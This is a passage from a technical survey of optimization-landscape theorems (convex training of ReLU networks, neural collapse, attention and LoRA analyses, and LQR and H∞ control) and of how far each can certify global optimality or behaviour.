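- a nonzero vᵢ gives u = vᵢ/√‖vᵢ‖ and α = √‖vᵢ‖;
- a nonzero wᵢ gives u = wᵢ/√‖wᵢ‖ and α = −√‖wᵢ‖.

Some optimal solution has at most n + 1 nonzero vectors, so the two problems have the same minimum whenever the network has at least n + 1 hidden neurons, and often when it has fewer.

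One example is a single neuron α·ReLU(ux) with two samples, x = 1 with label 1 and x = −1 with label 0. The neuron can be active on either sample but not both, and only being active on the first reduces the error. The convex program therefore reduces to minimizing ½(v − 1)² + βv over v ≥ 0. With β = 0.1, the solution is v = 0.9 and the minimum is 0.095. Ordinary training that starts with a negative u instead shrinks both weights toward zero, and the objective approaches 0.5.

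### A certificate of optimality

An admissible solution of this problem's dual is any vector z, with one entry per sample, such that |z·ReLU(Xu)| ≤ β for every u of length at most 1. Every network of any width then has an objective of at least

½‖y‖² − ½‖y − z‖².

To see why, let f be the vector of the network's outputs on the data. The network's weight decay penalty is at least β Σⱼ |αⱼ|‖uⱼ‖, which is at least z·f by the condition on z. The objective is therefore at least ½‖f − y‖² + z·f, and the minimum of this expression over all f is the bound above.

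Pilanci and Ergen prove that the best such bound equals the true minimum once the network is wide enough. In the example, z = (0.1, 0) satisfies the condition and gives a bound of 0.095, which proves that the solution is optimal. The same bound shows that the failed run, with an objective of 0.5, is far from optimal.

Unlike the second-order test, this endpoint check needs no landscape theorem to prove global optimality. The condition on z is hard to check because it must hold for every u. In Pilanci and Ergen's method, checking it means solving a convex problem for each pattern, so a full certificate requires the full list of patterns.

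### How many patterns there are

If the data matrix has rank r, the number of patterns P satisfies

P ≤ 2 Σₖ C(n − 1, k) ≤ 2r(e(n − 1)/r)ʳ,

where k runs from 0 to r − 1 and C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. For 1,000 samples, the first bound is 2,000 at rank 2 and about a million at rank 3. At rank 10 it is about 5 × 10²¹, and the simpler second bound is about 4 × 10²⁵. Pilanci and Ergen put the cost of a standard solver at order d³r³(n/r)³ʳ for inputs with d entries, or about 10⁶⁶ operations for 1,000 samples in ten dimensions.

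For a fixed rank, the running time is polynomial in the number of samples. This holds for convolutional networks because a 3 × 3 filter, for example, processes nine numbers at a time, which keeps the rank at 9 or below for images of any size. But at rank 9 the exponent is 27, so doubling the number of samples multiplies the running time by 134 million. The exponential growth with dimension is unavoidable unless P = NP, even for two hidden neurons.

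A convex problem can still be hard to solve. In *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever (2024) derive a different convex program, of manageable size, for networks of infinite width. One of its constraints makes it NP-hard. They relax that constraint so that the problem can be solved in polynomial time, and the relaxed version achieved competitive test accuracy on a range of classification tasks.

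Ergen and Pilanci reduce the number of patterns by computing them from a rank-k approximation of the data. For a ReLU network, they guarantee an objective of at most (1 + σ/β)² times the minimum, where σ is the largest singular value that the approximation drops. This guarantee is useful only if σ is small compared with β. In their synthetic test, σ was 1 and β was 0.1, so the guaranteed factor was 121, although the measured objective was closer to the minimum.

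### Sampling the patterns

In practice people solve the program with a small random sample of patterns. They get each pattern by drawing a random vector g and recording which training examples have a positive inner product with it. *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci, 2022) shows that the smaller program has the same minimum as the original problem if the sample includes every pattern that an optimal network uses and the network is wide enough for the program's solution. Nobody knows in advance which patterns an optimal network uses.

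Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, bound how much the minimum can rise when the convex program uses only a random sample of the activation patterns. They assume that the entries of X are independent standard Gaussians and that n is a fixed multiple of d, with d large. With high probability, the minimum of the sampled program is then at most C√(log 2n) times the true minimum, for some constant C. The number of patterns required grows only with log n or the number of neurons in the optimal network, whichever is larger. For 1,000 data points in 1,000 dimensions, where about 10³⁰¹ patterns exist, their formula gives roughly 7,400.

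The factor √(log 2n) is about 2.8 for a thousand samples and 3.8 for a million, but the theorem does not specify C. A network whose objective is three times the minimum may behave quite differently from the best one, and real data are not Gaussian. The result helps explain why sampling works, but it is too loose to show that a particular network meets a specification. In Kim and Pilanci's test with 300 samples in ten dimensions, about 30 neurons were enough to optimize the objective well.

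### What ordinary training finds

The convex program also describes where ordinary training can stop. Ergen and Pilanci prove that every stationary point of the original objective is the global optimum of a convex program restricted to m patterns, where m is the number of hidden neurons. Stationary points here are critical points, with the definition extended to cover kinks, and they include all local minima, good and bad. In the two-sample example, the failed run uses only the pattern that is on for x = −1. The best possible output with that pattern alone is zero, which gives the objective of 0.5 that the run approaches.

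The theorem involves a separate program for every choice of m patterns out of P, so it does not provide a usable list of minima. Some of these programs also have optima that are not stationary points, because the network could improve by switching to a pattern the program leaves out.

Kim and Pilanci use an earlier form of this result to study gradient methods. They assume that training changes fewer than half of the neurons' initial random patterns, and that those it changes are a random selection. Under these assumptions, any stationary point that training reaches is, with high probability, within the same logarithmic factor of the minimum. They checked how many patterns change on random data and on the MNIST handwritten digits.

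The theorem suggests a further endpoint check, which is to record a trained network's patterns and solve the convex program for those patterns alone. If the objective falls, training had not reached a stationary point, but even if it does not fall, the network may be at a bad minimum.

### Adding a Lipschitz bound

Because squared error is strictly convex in the predictions, all optimal networks give the same outputs on the training inputs, but they may differ on other inputs. Adding a Lipschitz bound L to the objective limits behavior on those other inputs. Under this bound, moving the input by any distance changes the output by at most L times that distance.

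Finding the smallest valid L is NP-hard for neural networks, but a known convex program computes an upper bound √ρ from the weights. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (Yin and Lesage-Landry, 2026) adds a multiple of ρ to the squared error and minimizes the sum. Because this combined problem is not convex, the method starts from a trained network and fixes each neuron's pattern and output weight, along with some auxiliary numbers in the formula for ρ. The remaining problem of choosing the hidden weights is convex. The method solves it, updates the auxiliary numbers, and repeats. The starting network satisfies all the constraints and no step can raise the objective, so the result is never worse than the start, though it may not be the global optimum.

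The experiments used networks with 100 hidden neurons on four small regression datasets from the UCI repository (servo, machine, solar and wine) and one synthetic task, with ten trials each. The starting networks came from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), adversarial training, or ADMM, an existing method for Lipschitz-regularized training that has no convergence guarantee. The table gives the average reduction in the training objective. The first two result columns cover runs with ordinary weight decay that started from SGD networks, and the last two cover runs with the Lipschitz penalty that started from ADMM networks.

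| Dataset | Weight decay, all 100 patterns | Weight decay, random 50 | Lipschitz, all 100 patterns | Lipschitz, random 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servo | 23.7% | 14.0% | 5.9% | −27.2% |
| Machine | 9.7% | 5.6% | 7.5% | −10.3% |
| Solar | 3.8% | −3.2% | 3.7% | −4.0% |
| Wine | 1.6% | −75.6% | 5.6% | −101.8% |
| Synthetic | 3.9% | −13.1% | 3.9% | −109.5% |

With all the patterns, the objective fell on every dataset, so Ergen and Pilanci's theorem implies that SGD had not even reached a stationary point. With a random half of the patterns, the guarantee no longer applies, and on two datasets the Lipschitz objective roughly doubled. Earlier convex methods allow both signs for every pattern, which doubles the number of hidden neurons when they keep all the patterns of a trained network. Yin and Lesage-Landry keep the number of neurons the same, so their gains do not come from a larger network.

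They also measured prediction error under attacks that shift the input by 0, 0.1 or 0.2 in the most damaging direction the attacker can find. In eight of the twelve UCI cases, their method alone had the lowest median error at all three sizes. These cases were machine with every starting network, solar with the adversarial training and ADMM networks, wine with the SGD and ADMM networks, and servo with the SGD network. They report no such result for the synthetic task.

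The Lipschitz bound covers all inputs, while an attack can test only particular ones. Anyone can recompute the bound from the finished weights without trusting the training process. It is therefore a guarantee about behavior, but a narrow one, because a network that always returns the same wrong answer has a Lipschitz bound of zero. The guarantee does not depend on convexity, which only helps find weights with both a low bound and a low error.

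An earlier convex approach, from Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2023), dealt with attacks directly. Adversarial training minimizes the loss under the worst allowed change to each input. Standard methods estimate that change by gradient steps, so they may miss the worst case. For networks with one hidden layer, Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi replaced this problem with a convex surrogate that a solver can minimize globally. Yin and Lesage-Landry object that the surrogate's solution isn't guaranteed to beat SGD, since the result depends on which patterns the program includes. Kim and Pilanci criticize a related method from the 2023 paper, for training without attacks, because it needs at least n/ξ neurons for n samples and an error threshold ξ. With 1,000 samples and a threshold of 0.01, that is 100,000 neurons.

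### More than one hidden layer

Ergen and Pilanci extended the approach to deeper ReLU networks in *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021), but only for parallel networks, which add up the outputs of many separate subnetworks. On the image datasets CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a convex version of a three-layer network trained faster than the non-convex version and was at least as accurate. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) states that ordinary deep networks, which have a single branch, have no convex reformulation of this kind.

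Depth also increases the number of patterns. The same paper studies networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, and shows that two hidden layers at least as wide as the number of training examples, n, can typically produce all 2ⁿ patterns. Low-rank data keep the number down with one hidden layer but not with two. The paper therefore samples patterns, and its dual certificate proves only that the solution is optimal for the sampled patterns, so a network could pass this check and still be far from the best one. On small sequence tasks, the convex method beat standard training at addition and at a test of logical memory, and matched it on MNIST digits presented as sequences. On two harder versions of addition, it did worse than a simpler method that trains only the output layer.

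### Measured accuracy

On small tabular datasets, convex and ordinary training are about equally accurate. Mishkin and colleagues compared their median test accuracy over five runs on each of 20 UCI datasets. For ReLU networks, the convex method was more accurate than Adam, a standard optimizer, on seven datasets, less accurate on nine and equal on four. Its main advantage was reliability. On one dataset, its median accuracy was 89.9 percent, while Adam's was 36.5 percent. In a separate synthetic test, SGD got stuck in four of ten runs while the convex solver always reached perfect training accuracy, though the solver's activation patterns included all those that SGD had visited.

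Ergen and Pilanci report these test accuracies for image classification with one hidden layer:

| Dataset | Ordinary | Convex | Ordinary, preprocessed images | Convex, preprocessed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.2% | 56.9% | 77.7% | 81.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.0% | 90.6% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.0% | 26.8% | 47.7% | 53.9% |

These results have no certificates of global optimality, because the program used only a sample of the patterns. The convex model is also larger than the ordinary network, so some of the gain may come from size. As written in the paper, the CIFAR-10 program has a vector for each pattern, sign and class, or about 250 million numbers, while the ordinary network has about 13 million weights.

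In *CRONOS*, Feng, Frangella and Pilanci (2024) scale convex training of networks with one hidden layer to ImageNet, a standard large image dataset. They prove that their method converges to the minimum of the convex program under mild assumptions. *CRONOS* also describes a variant that trains deeper networks of any architecture by alternating between convex training and updates to the other layers.

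The largest models so far are language models with a small convex part on top. In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, Feng and Pilanci (2026) froze models of up to 8 billion parameters and trained a one-hidden-layer network on their internal features to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. They compared this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that adjusts the language model itself. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they measured how often an AI judge preferred each method's answers to GPT-4's, correcting for length. The convex method scored 40.9 percent on tutoring data (DPO scored 40.7), 27.6 percent on film reviews (DPO 21.8) and 20.6 percent on general instructions (DPO 18.9). On the tutoring data, it used less than a fifth of DPO's computation.

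Feng and Pilanci's guarantee of global optimality covers only the added network. The final stage is logistic regression on fixed features, which is convex however those features were produced. They point out that freezing the language model may prevent it from learning deeper changes, and that the added network models which of two answers people prefer, not the probability of a whole text. The guarantee therefore does not cover what the language model will write.

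## Parts of language models: output layers, embeddings, attention and adapters

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding gives each token a vector, attention layers combine each token's vector with those of earlier tokens, and an output layer turns the result into a score for every possible next token. Each existing landscape theorem covers only one of these parts and replaces the rest of the network with something simpler, so its value for verification depends on what the simplification removes.

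### Output layers and neural collapse

In a classifier with K classes, the earlier layers compute a feature vector h, and the output layer multiplies h by a matrix W and adds a bias. The unconstrained-features model drops the earlier layers and directly optimizes a separate h for each training example. The justification is that a large enough network could produce any features required.

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, studied this model with cross-entropy loss and weight decay on W, the bias and the features. They proved that the landscape is benign if all classes have equally many examples and the features have more than K dimensions. Apart from rotation, all the global minima have the same form:

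- All examples of a class share one feature vector.
- The K class vectors have equal length, and every pair is separated by the same angle, as wide as K vectors allow. The angle is 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.
- The row of W for each class points in the same direction as that class's vector.

Researchers had already observed this pattern in trained image classifiers and named it neural collapse.

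The proof relies on a spare direction, much like the argument for tree tensor networks. Let H be the matrix whose columns are the features, and let G be the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the scores WH. Because the features have more dimensions than there are classes, some unit vector a satisfies Wa = 0. At a critical point, the features have no component along a either, because only weight decay acts on that component. Now add uaᵀ to W and avᵀ to H. The scores change by exactly uvᵀ, and to second order the loss changes by

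⟨G, uvᵀ⟩ + ½λ‖u‖² + ½μ‖v‖²,

where λ and μ are the strengths of weight decay on W and H. If the largest singular value of G is above √(λμ), some u and v make this sum negative, so the point is a strict saddle. Otherwise the point meets the optimality conditions of a convex problem in the product WH, which makes it a global minimum.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) obtained similar results for squared error in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss*. The landscape is benign for any number of feature dimensions when there is no bias, but their proof for the case with a bias again requires more than K dimensions.

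Language models do not meet this requirement because their classes are the tokens of the vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, while their features typically have a few thousand dimensions. Squared error without a bias would allow more classes than feature dimensions, but language models train with cross-entropy. Token frequencies are also very uneven, and the same context can continue in many ways.

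With fewer feature dimensions than classes, global minima can also behave differently from one another. For three classes, one feature dimension, and squared error with a bias, Zhou and colleagues' formula gives class features that are the best one-dimensional approximation of the three-way arrangement. Infinitely many approximations are equally good. One places the classes at positions proportional to 1, −1 and 0, so the classifier recognizes the first two classes but gives all three answers equal scores on the third. Another uses 2, −1 and −1, so the classifier recognizes the first class but cannot tell the other two apart. Both have the same loss, so claim 4 of the safety argument, that all global minima behave alike, fails even on the training examples.

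Real networks collapse when they have enough dimensions. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on small images with three different optimizers, and all three runs approached the predicted arrangement. Because the best W is known in advance, they also fixed it from the start and shrank the features to K dimensions, which cut memory use by more than 20 percent without lowering test accuracy.

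However, collapse describes only the training set. It appears even when the training labels are random, so it is not evidence that a network has learned anything useful. Zhou and colleagues found that different optimizers all produced collapse but gave notably different accuracy on new images. The theorem cannot predict this difference because the unconstrained-features model has no inputs, only a list of training examples.

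Analyses that include more of the network have produced weaker results. Zhou and colleagues describe one that identifies the global minima for models with two or three layers but does not classify the other critical points. They also describe work on deep networks with weight decay that proves collapse only for solutions that satisfy an extra assumption.

### Embeddings much smaller than the vocabulary

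*Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models* (November 2026) analyzes a language model that predicts the next token from the current token alone. Each token has an input embedding and an output embedding, both with d dimensions. The score for token j after token i is the inner product of i's input embedding and j's output embedding, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With V tokens, the model has 2Vd parameters. Earlier theorems about training usually assumed that the embeddings were fixed or that d was at least V, but in real models d is much smaller than V.

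The paper measures success by the gain, which is 0 for a model that assigns every next token the same probability and 1 for a model that assigns the true probabilities. If d is at least some constant times √V (√V is about 224 for 50,000 tokens), perturbed gradient descent with weight decay reaches a gain above 7/8 from a random start in polynomial time. With high probability, the gain stays above 7/8 after the first 1/d of the run.

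The central step is to prove the lemma mentioned earlier, that a point with a high loss and a small gradient has a direction of downward curvature. As in matrix recovery, this direction comes from the true solution. Let F be the training objective and F* its value at a comparison point whose scores are nearly the true ones. The proof places the comparison embeddings along different directions of the d-dimensional space and shows that for at least one placement the curvature is at most

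O(V/d² + 1/d) + (a term proportional to the gradient) − 2(F − F*).

The first term comes from the softmax. For each current token, the curvatures of the cross-entropy along all V scores add up to 1 − Σp², where p are the predicted probabilities. This total is at most 1, so the curvature cannot be large in many directions, and some placement has little of it. If d is a large enough multiple of √V and the gradient is small, the first two terms are small. The curvature is then negative wherever F is clearly above F*, so any approximate second-order stationary point in the region that training reaches has a high gain. The rest of the proof shows that training reaches such points often and that the objective rises very little between them.

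This guarantee holds even if training stops short of a minimum, as it seems to for large language models. But it only covers an average that weights every current token equally, so with 50,000 tokens, the model could predict very badly after one of them and still have a gain above 7/8.

The assumptions also exclude ordinary text. The table of true log-probabilities, shifted so that each row averages zero, must have a fixed low rank and no entry larger than B in absolute value. With a vocabulary of V tokens, no next token can then have a probability above eᴮ/V. The paper's first experiments use B = 3, which for 50,000 tokens would give a limit of 0.04 percent, far too low for "York" after "New". The theorem permits a larger B, but its unspecified constants depend on B.

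Many language models tie their embeddings, so each token uses the same vector as input and output. Tying allows a guarantee about tokens that never appear as the current token in training. Training still updates their vectors because they appear as possible next tokens. If the observed tokens cover every direction of the true embeddings and d is at least of order V^(2/3), the model also predicts well after the unseen tokens. The proof assumes that the learned vectors stay bounded, which is not proved but held in all the paper's main runs with tied embeddings. With up to 256 tokens, the gain on unseen tokens ended above 0.96 with tied embeddings and near zero without. In larger tests with up to 16,384 tokens and a true table of rank 8, the lowest such gain was 0.968.

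Tying also limits what the model can represent. If tokens i and j have vectors x and y, then j can be likelier than i after i only if x·y is above x·x, and i can be likelier than j after j only if x·y is above y·y. These conditions cannot both hold, because ‖x − y‖² would then be negative. But "that is" and "is that" are both more common in English than "that that" and "is is". A tied model with a one-token context cannot reproduce this pattern, so the theorem for that model does not cover such text.

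### One attention layer

An attention layer takes a weighted average of information from the tokens it reads. In most designs, the weights are a softmax of similarity scores. Most theorems about attention concern a single layer doing in-context learning, where the prompt contains solved examples of a new task and the model must solve another example without changing its parameters.

*Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Li, Duan and Liang, 2025) studies prompts that list inputs with the values of an unknown function. It proves that gradient descent from zero weights brings the squared error near zero in polynomial time for a broad class of nonlinear functions. Every input is one of K fixed vectors, and the prompts are long enough to contain each vector many times, so the attention layer only has to find the examples with the same input as the query and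 copy their answer. The theorem covers only training that starts from zero weights and does not describe the rest of the loss landscape.

Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, prove that a minimum is unique within a small slice of the parameter space. Their prompts contain n random points in d dimensions, each labeled by which side of a hidden plane it lies on. The transformer layer receives a guess for the plane's direction and is trained to return a better one, computed by one step of gradient descent on the labeled points with step size α.

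The layer has 8d² weights. Training on the population loss from zero leaves only two free numbers, C₁ and C₂, because the data look the same from every direction. If n is at least of order d², the loss has a unique local minimum in the rectangle

0 ≤ C₁ ≤ 2α·exp(σ²/2), 0 ≤ C₂ ≤ 2,

where σ is the spread of the inputs. Training never leaves this rectangle, and its distance from the minimum falls exponentially. The minimum is within order 1/d of C₁ = α·exp(σ²/2) and C₂ = 1, so the theorem gives the trained weights almost explicitly. It does not rule out bad minima elsewhere among the 8d² dimensions, though, and the noise in gradients from finite samples would push the weights off the slice.

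Because softmax weights always add up to 1, the trained layer computes the gradient divided by the loss, a method known as normalized gradient descent, rather than the step it was trained to copy. No setting of the layer's parameters reproduces that step exactly, and normalized gradient descent is the best approximation. It works well here: applying the trained layer L times recovers the hidden direction with an error of order log n/(αL) + d/n, apart from a logarithmic factor in the second term, and this holds for many input distributions besides the one used in training. But someone who took the training target as the specification would have been wrong about what the layer computes at the optimum.

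Other results are local. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) train a layer without a softmax to copy a standard reinforcement-learning update. The best weights form a curve, like xy = 1 in the running example, and they prove convergence only from starting points near that curve.

A transformer can also get stuck on very simple data. According to *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models*, Makkuva and colleagues showed in 2024 that training can converge to local minima when a Markov chain generates the data using only two symbols. Whether it does depends on the data and the starting weights.

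### Adapters whose failures are visible

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by freezing each chosen weight matrix W₀ and adding a trainable matrix ABᵀ to it, where A and B each have only r columns. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 17 million. A usually starts at random values and B at zero, so ABᵀ is zero at first.

Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, assume that the change is small enough for the network's outputs to depend on it almost linearly. With a standard loss, the problem is then convex in the product ABᵀ but not in A and B separately. For N training examples with K outputs each, they prove that there are no spurious minima if

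r(r + 1)/2 > KN.

The proof resembles the one for neural collapse. If A and B together have a spare direction, any second-order stationary point is a global minimum. A stationary point without a spare direction would have to satisfy r(r + 1)/2 conditions with only KN adjustable numbers, which is generically impossible. Here "generically" means for almost every choice of a small random penalty added to the loss, so the theorem does not cover the usual case without that penalty.

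The required rank is modest for small classification tasks. In the paper's tests, with 32 examples and two classes, it is 11. But for 100 predicted tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, it is 3,162, whereas typical adapters have ranks between 4 and 16. Training can be slow even without bad minima, and the tests took longer to converge at lower ranks.

Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails*, drop the linear approximation. They accept that bad minima may exist and show how to recognize them. Their theorem assumes that the best change X*, with no limit on rank, has rank r* below r. It also assumes that, for changes of rank at most r within a distance D of X*, the slope of the loss grows at a rate of at least α > 0 as the change moves away from X*, and the curvature of the loss in certain directions is at most β.

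Let σₖ be the k-th largest singular value of the trained change, and suppose that training has reached a second-order stationary point within the distance D. If

σᵣ ≤ (2α/β) · σᵣ*,

the point is a global minimum. Otherwise it is a bad solution, which uses all r directions substantially and lies far from X*. The reason is that an adapter can replace its weakest direction with one that would lower the loss. If the weakest direction contributes little, the replacement costs little, so a stationary point can remain only if there is almost nothing left to gain.

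Kim and colleagues estimated α and β by random sampling on RoBERTa-base, an older language model with about 125 million parameters:

| Adapter rank r | β/α | Threshold 2α/β |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.0 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 18.7 | 0.11 |
| 32 | 321 | 0.006 |
| 64 | none, because α is negative | none |

For a sentiment task with a weight decay of 0.01, they found the best change had rank 3. An adapter of rank 8 therefore passes if its eighth singular value is at most a quarter of its third. When several matrices have adapters, each adapter must pass. Anyone can compute the singular values quickly from A and B without access to the training process.

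In one experiment, training from zero ended at a small, low-rank change to the weights, while training from large random values got stuck at a large, high-rank change that performed poorly on new examples. Smaller random starts did not lead to bad minima. Weight decay helps by favoring low rank, and the theorem depends on this. Without weight decay, the best change for the sentiment task had rank 749, far above the rank of any ordinary adapter.

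A characterized landscape makes this kind of endpoint check possible. The check isn't yet a certificate, because nobody knows the exact values of α, β and r*, and the theorem does not cover endpoints farther than D from X*. The known bound on the size of X* is the loss before fine-tuning divided by the weight decay. For a two-way task on which the model starts out guessing, this bound is about 0.69/0.01 = 69, but the paper tested its assumptions only up to a distance of 5. The check also concerns only the fine-tuning loss, so an adapter that fits harmful training data perfectly would pass.

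### What people have measured in whole models

Researchers have measured the loss landscapes of complete language models but have not proved theorems about their minima. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) adds random noise to all the weights of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tests their knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. The scores do not change at all until the noise reaches a certain level, beyond which the models quickly lose the ability being tested. The basins, the regions where the scores stay constant, are wider in larger models. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the paper concludes with 99 percent confidence that more than 90 percent of random directions leave the safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01.

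A basin in this sense is not a minimum of the training loss. Answers are scored as right or wrong, so the scores do not reflect small changes in probability. Measures based on probabilities showed a smooth landscape without flat-bottomed basins.

The basins also do not protect against deliberately chosen changes to the weights. In the worst direction, a very small step destroys every ability the paper tested. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples removed a model's safety behavior but left its mathematics and coding intact. The estimates of α and β for adapters came from random samples, so this difference between random and worst-case directions is a reason to doubt them.

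Other measurements concern the path of training. Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, start from a bound that convex theory gives for gradient descent and use it as a formula for the final loss:

L∞ + a/(Tη) + bη.

Here T is the number of steps, and η is the peak step size in a schedule that later lowers the step size suitably. With the best η, the distance from L∞ shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many steps. Bu and colleagues also used a more detailed formula that covers the whole loss curve. They fitted its constants to the first half of a training run and predicted the second half. The predictions explained at least 95 percent of the variation in the loss, both for an image classifier and for a language model with 124 million parameters. They also cite a 2025 finding by Schaipp and colleagues that the loss curves from training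 Llama language models closely resemble those of convex problems.

In convex theory, a and b come from the distance to the minimum and the size of the gradients, and L∞ is the global minimum of the loss. Bu and colleagues instead fit all three to the data and define L∞ as the loss that training approaches, so the formula could fit just as well if training were converging to a bad minimum.

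## Control and reinforcement learning

In control and reinforcement learning, the loss scores a system's actions rather than the output errors considered so far, so the optimum is itself a behavior. This makes it easier to get from a landscape theorem to a guarantee, provided the loss includes whatever the specification is about.

### Linear-quadratic control

In the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a system has a state x, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and moves according to

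xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ.

The controller is a matrix K that sets the input to uₜ = −Kxₜ. Its cost C(K) is the sum over time of xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ, averaged over random starting states. Q weights deviations of the state from zero, and R weights control effort.

The cost is not convex in the controller. With A = 0, B = I and two state variables, one controller can set the first variable to four times the second's previous value and the second to zero, while another does the same with the variables swapped. Either controller brings the state to zero within two steps. Their average sets each variable to twice the other's previous value, so the state doubles in size at every step and the cost is infinite.

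Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, prove that the cost has a property called gradient domination:

C(K) − C(K*) ≤ λ‖∇C(K)‖²,

where K* is the best controller and λ depends on the problem. Every critical point is therefore a global minimum, and there are no saddles. An endpoint check needs only the gradient. The theorem assumes that the random starting states cover every direction, because otherwise a controller could be wrong in a direction that never affects the cost.

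The proof compares K with any other controller K′. Their difference in cost is a quadratic function of K − K′, weighted by how much time K′ spends in each state. The minimum of this quadratic is proportional to the squared gradient at K, so no controller can improve on K by more than that amount.

With one state variable and A = B = Q = R = 1, a controller k is stable for k between 0 and 2, and its cost is

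C(k) = 1/(2k) + 5/(2(2 − k)) − 1

if the starting state has a mean square of 1. The minimum is about 1.618, at k ≈ 0.618, and λ is about 1.17. A gradient of 0.01 therefore proves that the cost is within 0.00012 of the minimum.

Convergence needs a separate proof because the cost becomes infinite at the edge of the stable range. At k = 1.9 the slope is about 250, so a step size of 0.01 would move k to −0.6, where the system is unstable. Fazel and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches the optimum in polynomial time if the step size is small enough, with the limit depending on the starting cost. A Gauss–Newton method, which rescales the gradient, cuts the remaining gap to the optimum by at least 85 percent per step in the example above. Fazel and colleagues also prove convergence when A and B are unknown and training can only simulate slightly altered controllers and compare their costs.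 All of these results require a starting controller that already stabilizes the system.

*Revisiting Strong Duality, Hidden Convexity, and Gradient Dominance* (2025) finds that gradient domination needs slightly stronger assumptions than strong duality, meaning that the best dual bound equals the minimum cost. *Policy Gradient Converges to the Globally Optimal Policy for Nearly Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) proves that training also converges to the global minimum for nearly linear systems when it starts from the controller for the linear part.

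### A cost that bounds the worst case

Minimal average cost is a weak specification. In linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, where the controller has only noisy, partial measurements, the optimal controller has no guaranteed stability margin, so a small error in the model of the system can make the closed loop unstable.

Robust control, or H∞ control, instead minimizes the worst case, which is the most damage that any disturbance with limited energy can do. Limited energy means that the disturbance's squared size adds up to at most 1 over time. The objective is nonconvex, and because it contains a maximum, it also has kinks.

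Zheng, Pai and Tang (2023), in *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part I*, prove that for both LQG and H∞ control, every stationary point in a large class of controllers, which they call non-degenerate, is a global minimum. These controllers have a memory of past measurements. *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part II* (2024) gives the general method of proof, extended convex lifting, and an example small enough to solve by hand. The state x obeys

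dx/dt = −x + u + w,

with control u = kx and disturbance w. The damage is the total of 0.1x² + u² over time, starting from x = 0. The square root of the worst-case damage is

J(k) = √(0.1 + k²) / (1 − k), for k < 1.

Its minimum is about 0.3015, at k = −0.1. Squaring the minimum gives 1/11, so at this k no disturbance of any shape can cause damage greater than 1/11 of its own energy.

### How the lifting proves it

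The lifting adds a variable p > 0 and treats px² as stored energy. Suppose that at every moment, whatever x and w are,

d(px²)/dt + (0.1x² + u²)/γ ≤ γw².

Adding this up over time shows that the damage is at most γ² times the energy of the disturbance, so p certifies that J(k) ≤ γ. Working out the worst w turns the condition into p² + 0.1 + k² ≤ 2γp(1 − k). It is not convex in k and p, but with the new variables s = 1/p and y = k/p it becomes

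1 + 0.1s² + y² ≤ 2γ(s − y),

which describes a convex set of points (γ, s, y).

The controller k = 0 is suboptimal, with J = 0.316. It corresponds to the point (0.316, 3.16, 0) in the convex set, and the optimum corresponds to (0.3015, 3.015, −0.3015). The straight line between these points stays inside the set, and γ falls at a constant rate along it. Converting back through k = y/s gives a smooth path of controllers whose worst case J never exceeds γ. Halfway along the line, k is about −0.049, γ is 0.309 and J is 0.305. Since J starts to fall as soon as the path leaves k = 0, k = 0 cannot be a stationary point. The same argument applies to every other suboptimal controller.

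The argument needs a certificate p that is exact at the starting controller, meaning that γ equals J. Controllers with such a certificate are called non-degenerate. When the controller measures the whole state, every stable controller is non-degenerate under standard assumptions. With partial measurements, some controllers are degenerate, and in the LQG landscape these include suboptimal saddle points.

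### From exact to approximate optimality

These theorems concern exact stationary points, which no algorithm is guaranteed to find in finite time when a general cost has kinks. Soleymani and Jaillet (2026), in *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search*, partly address this problem for controllers with memory. They fix the coordinates of the controller's memory, which do not affect its behavior, and bound how far its cost is from optimal by the size of the smallest generalized gradient times a factor from the lifting. On any bounded, closed set of certified controllers, a controller whose smallest generalized gradient has size ε therefore has a cost within a constant times ε of the best in the set. The constant depends on the distance to the optimum in the lifted variables, so using the bound as an endpoint check requires estimating that distance.

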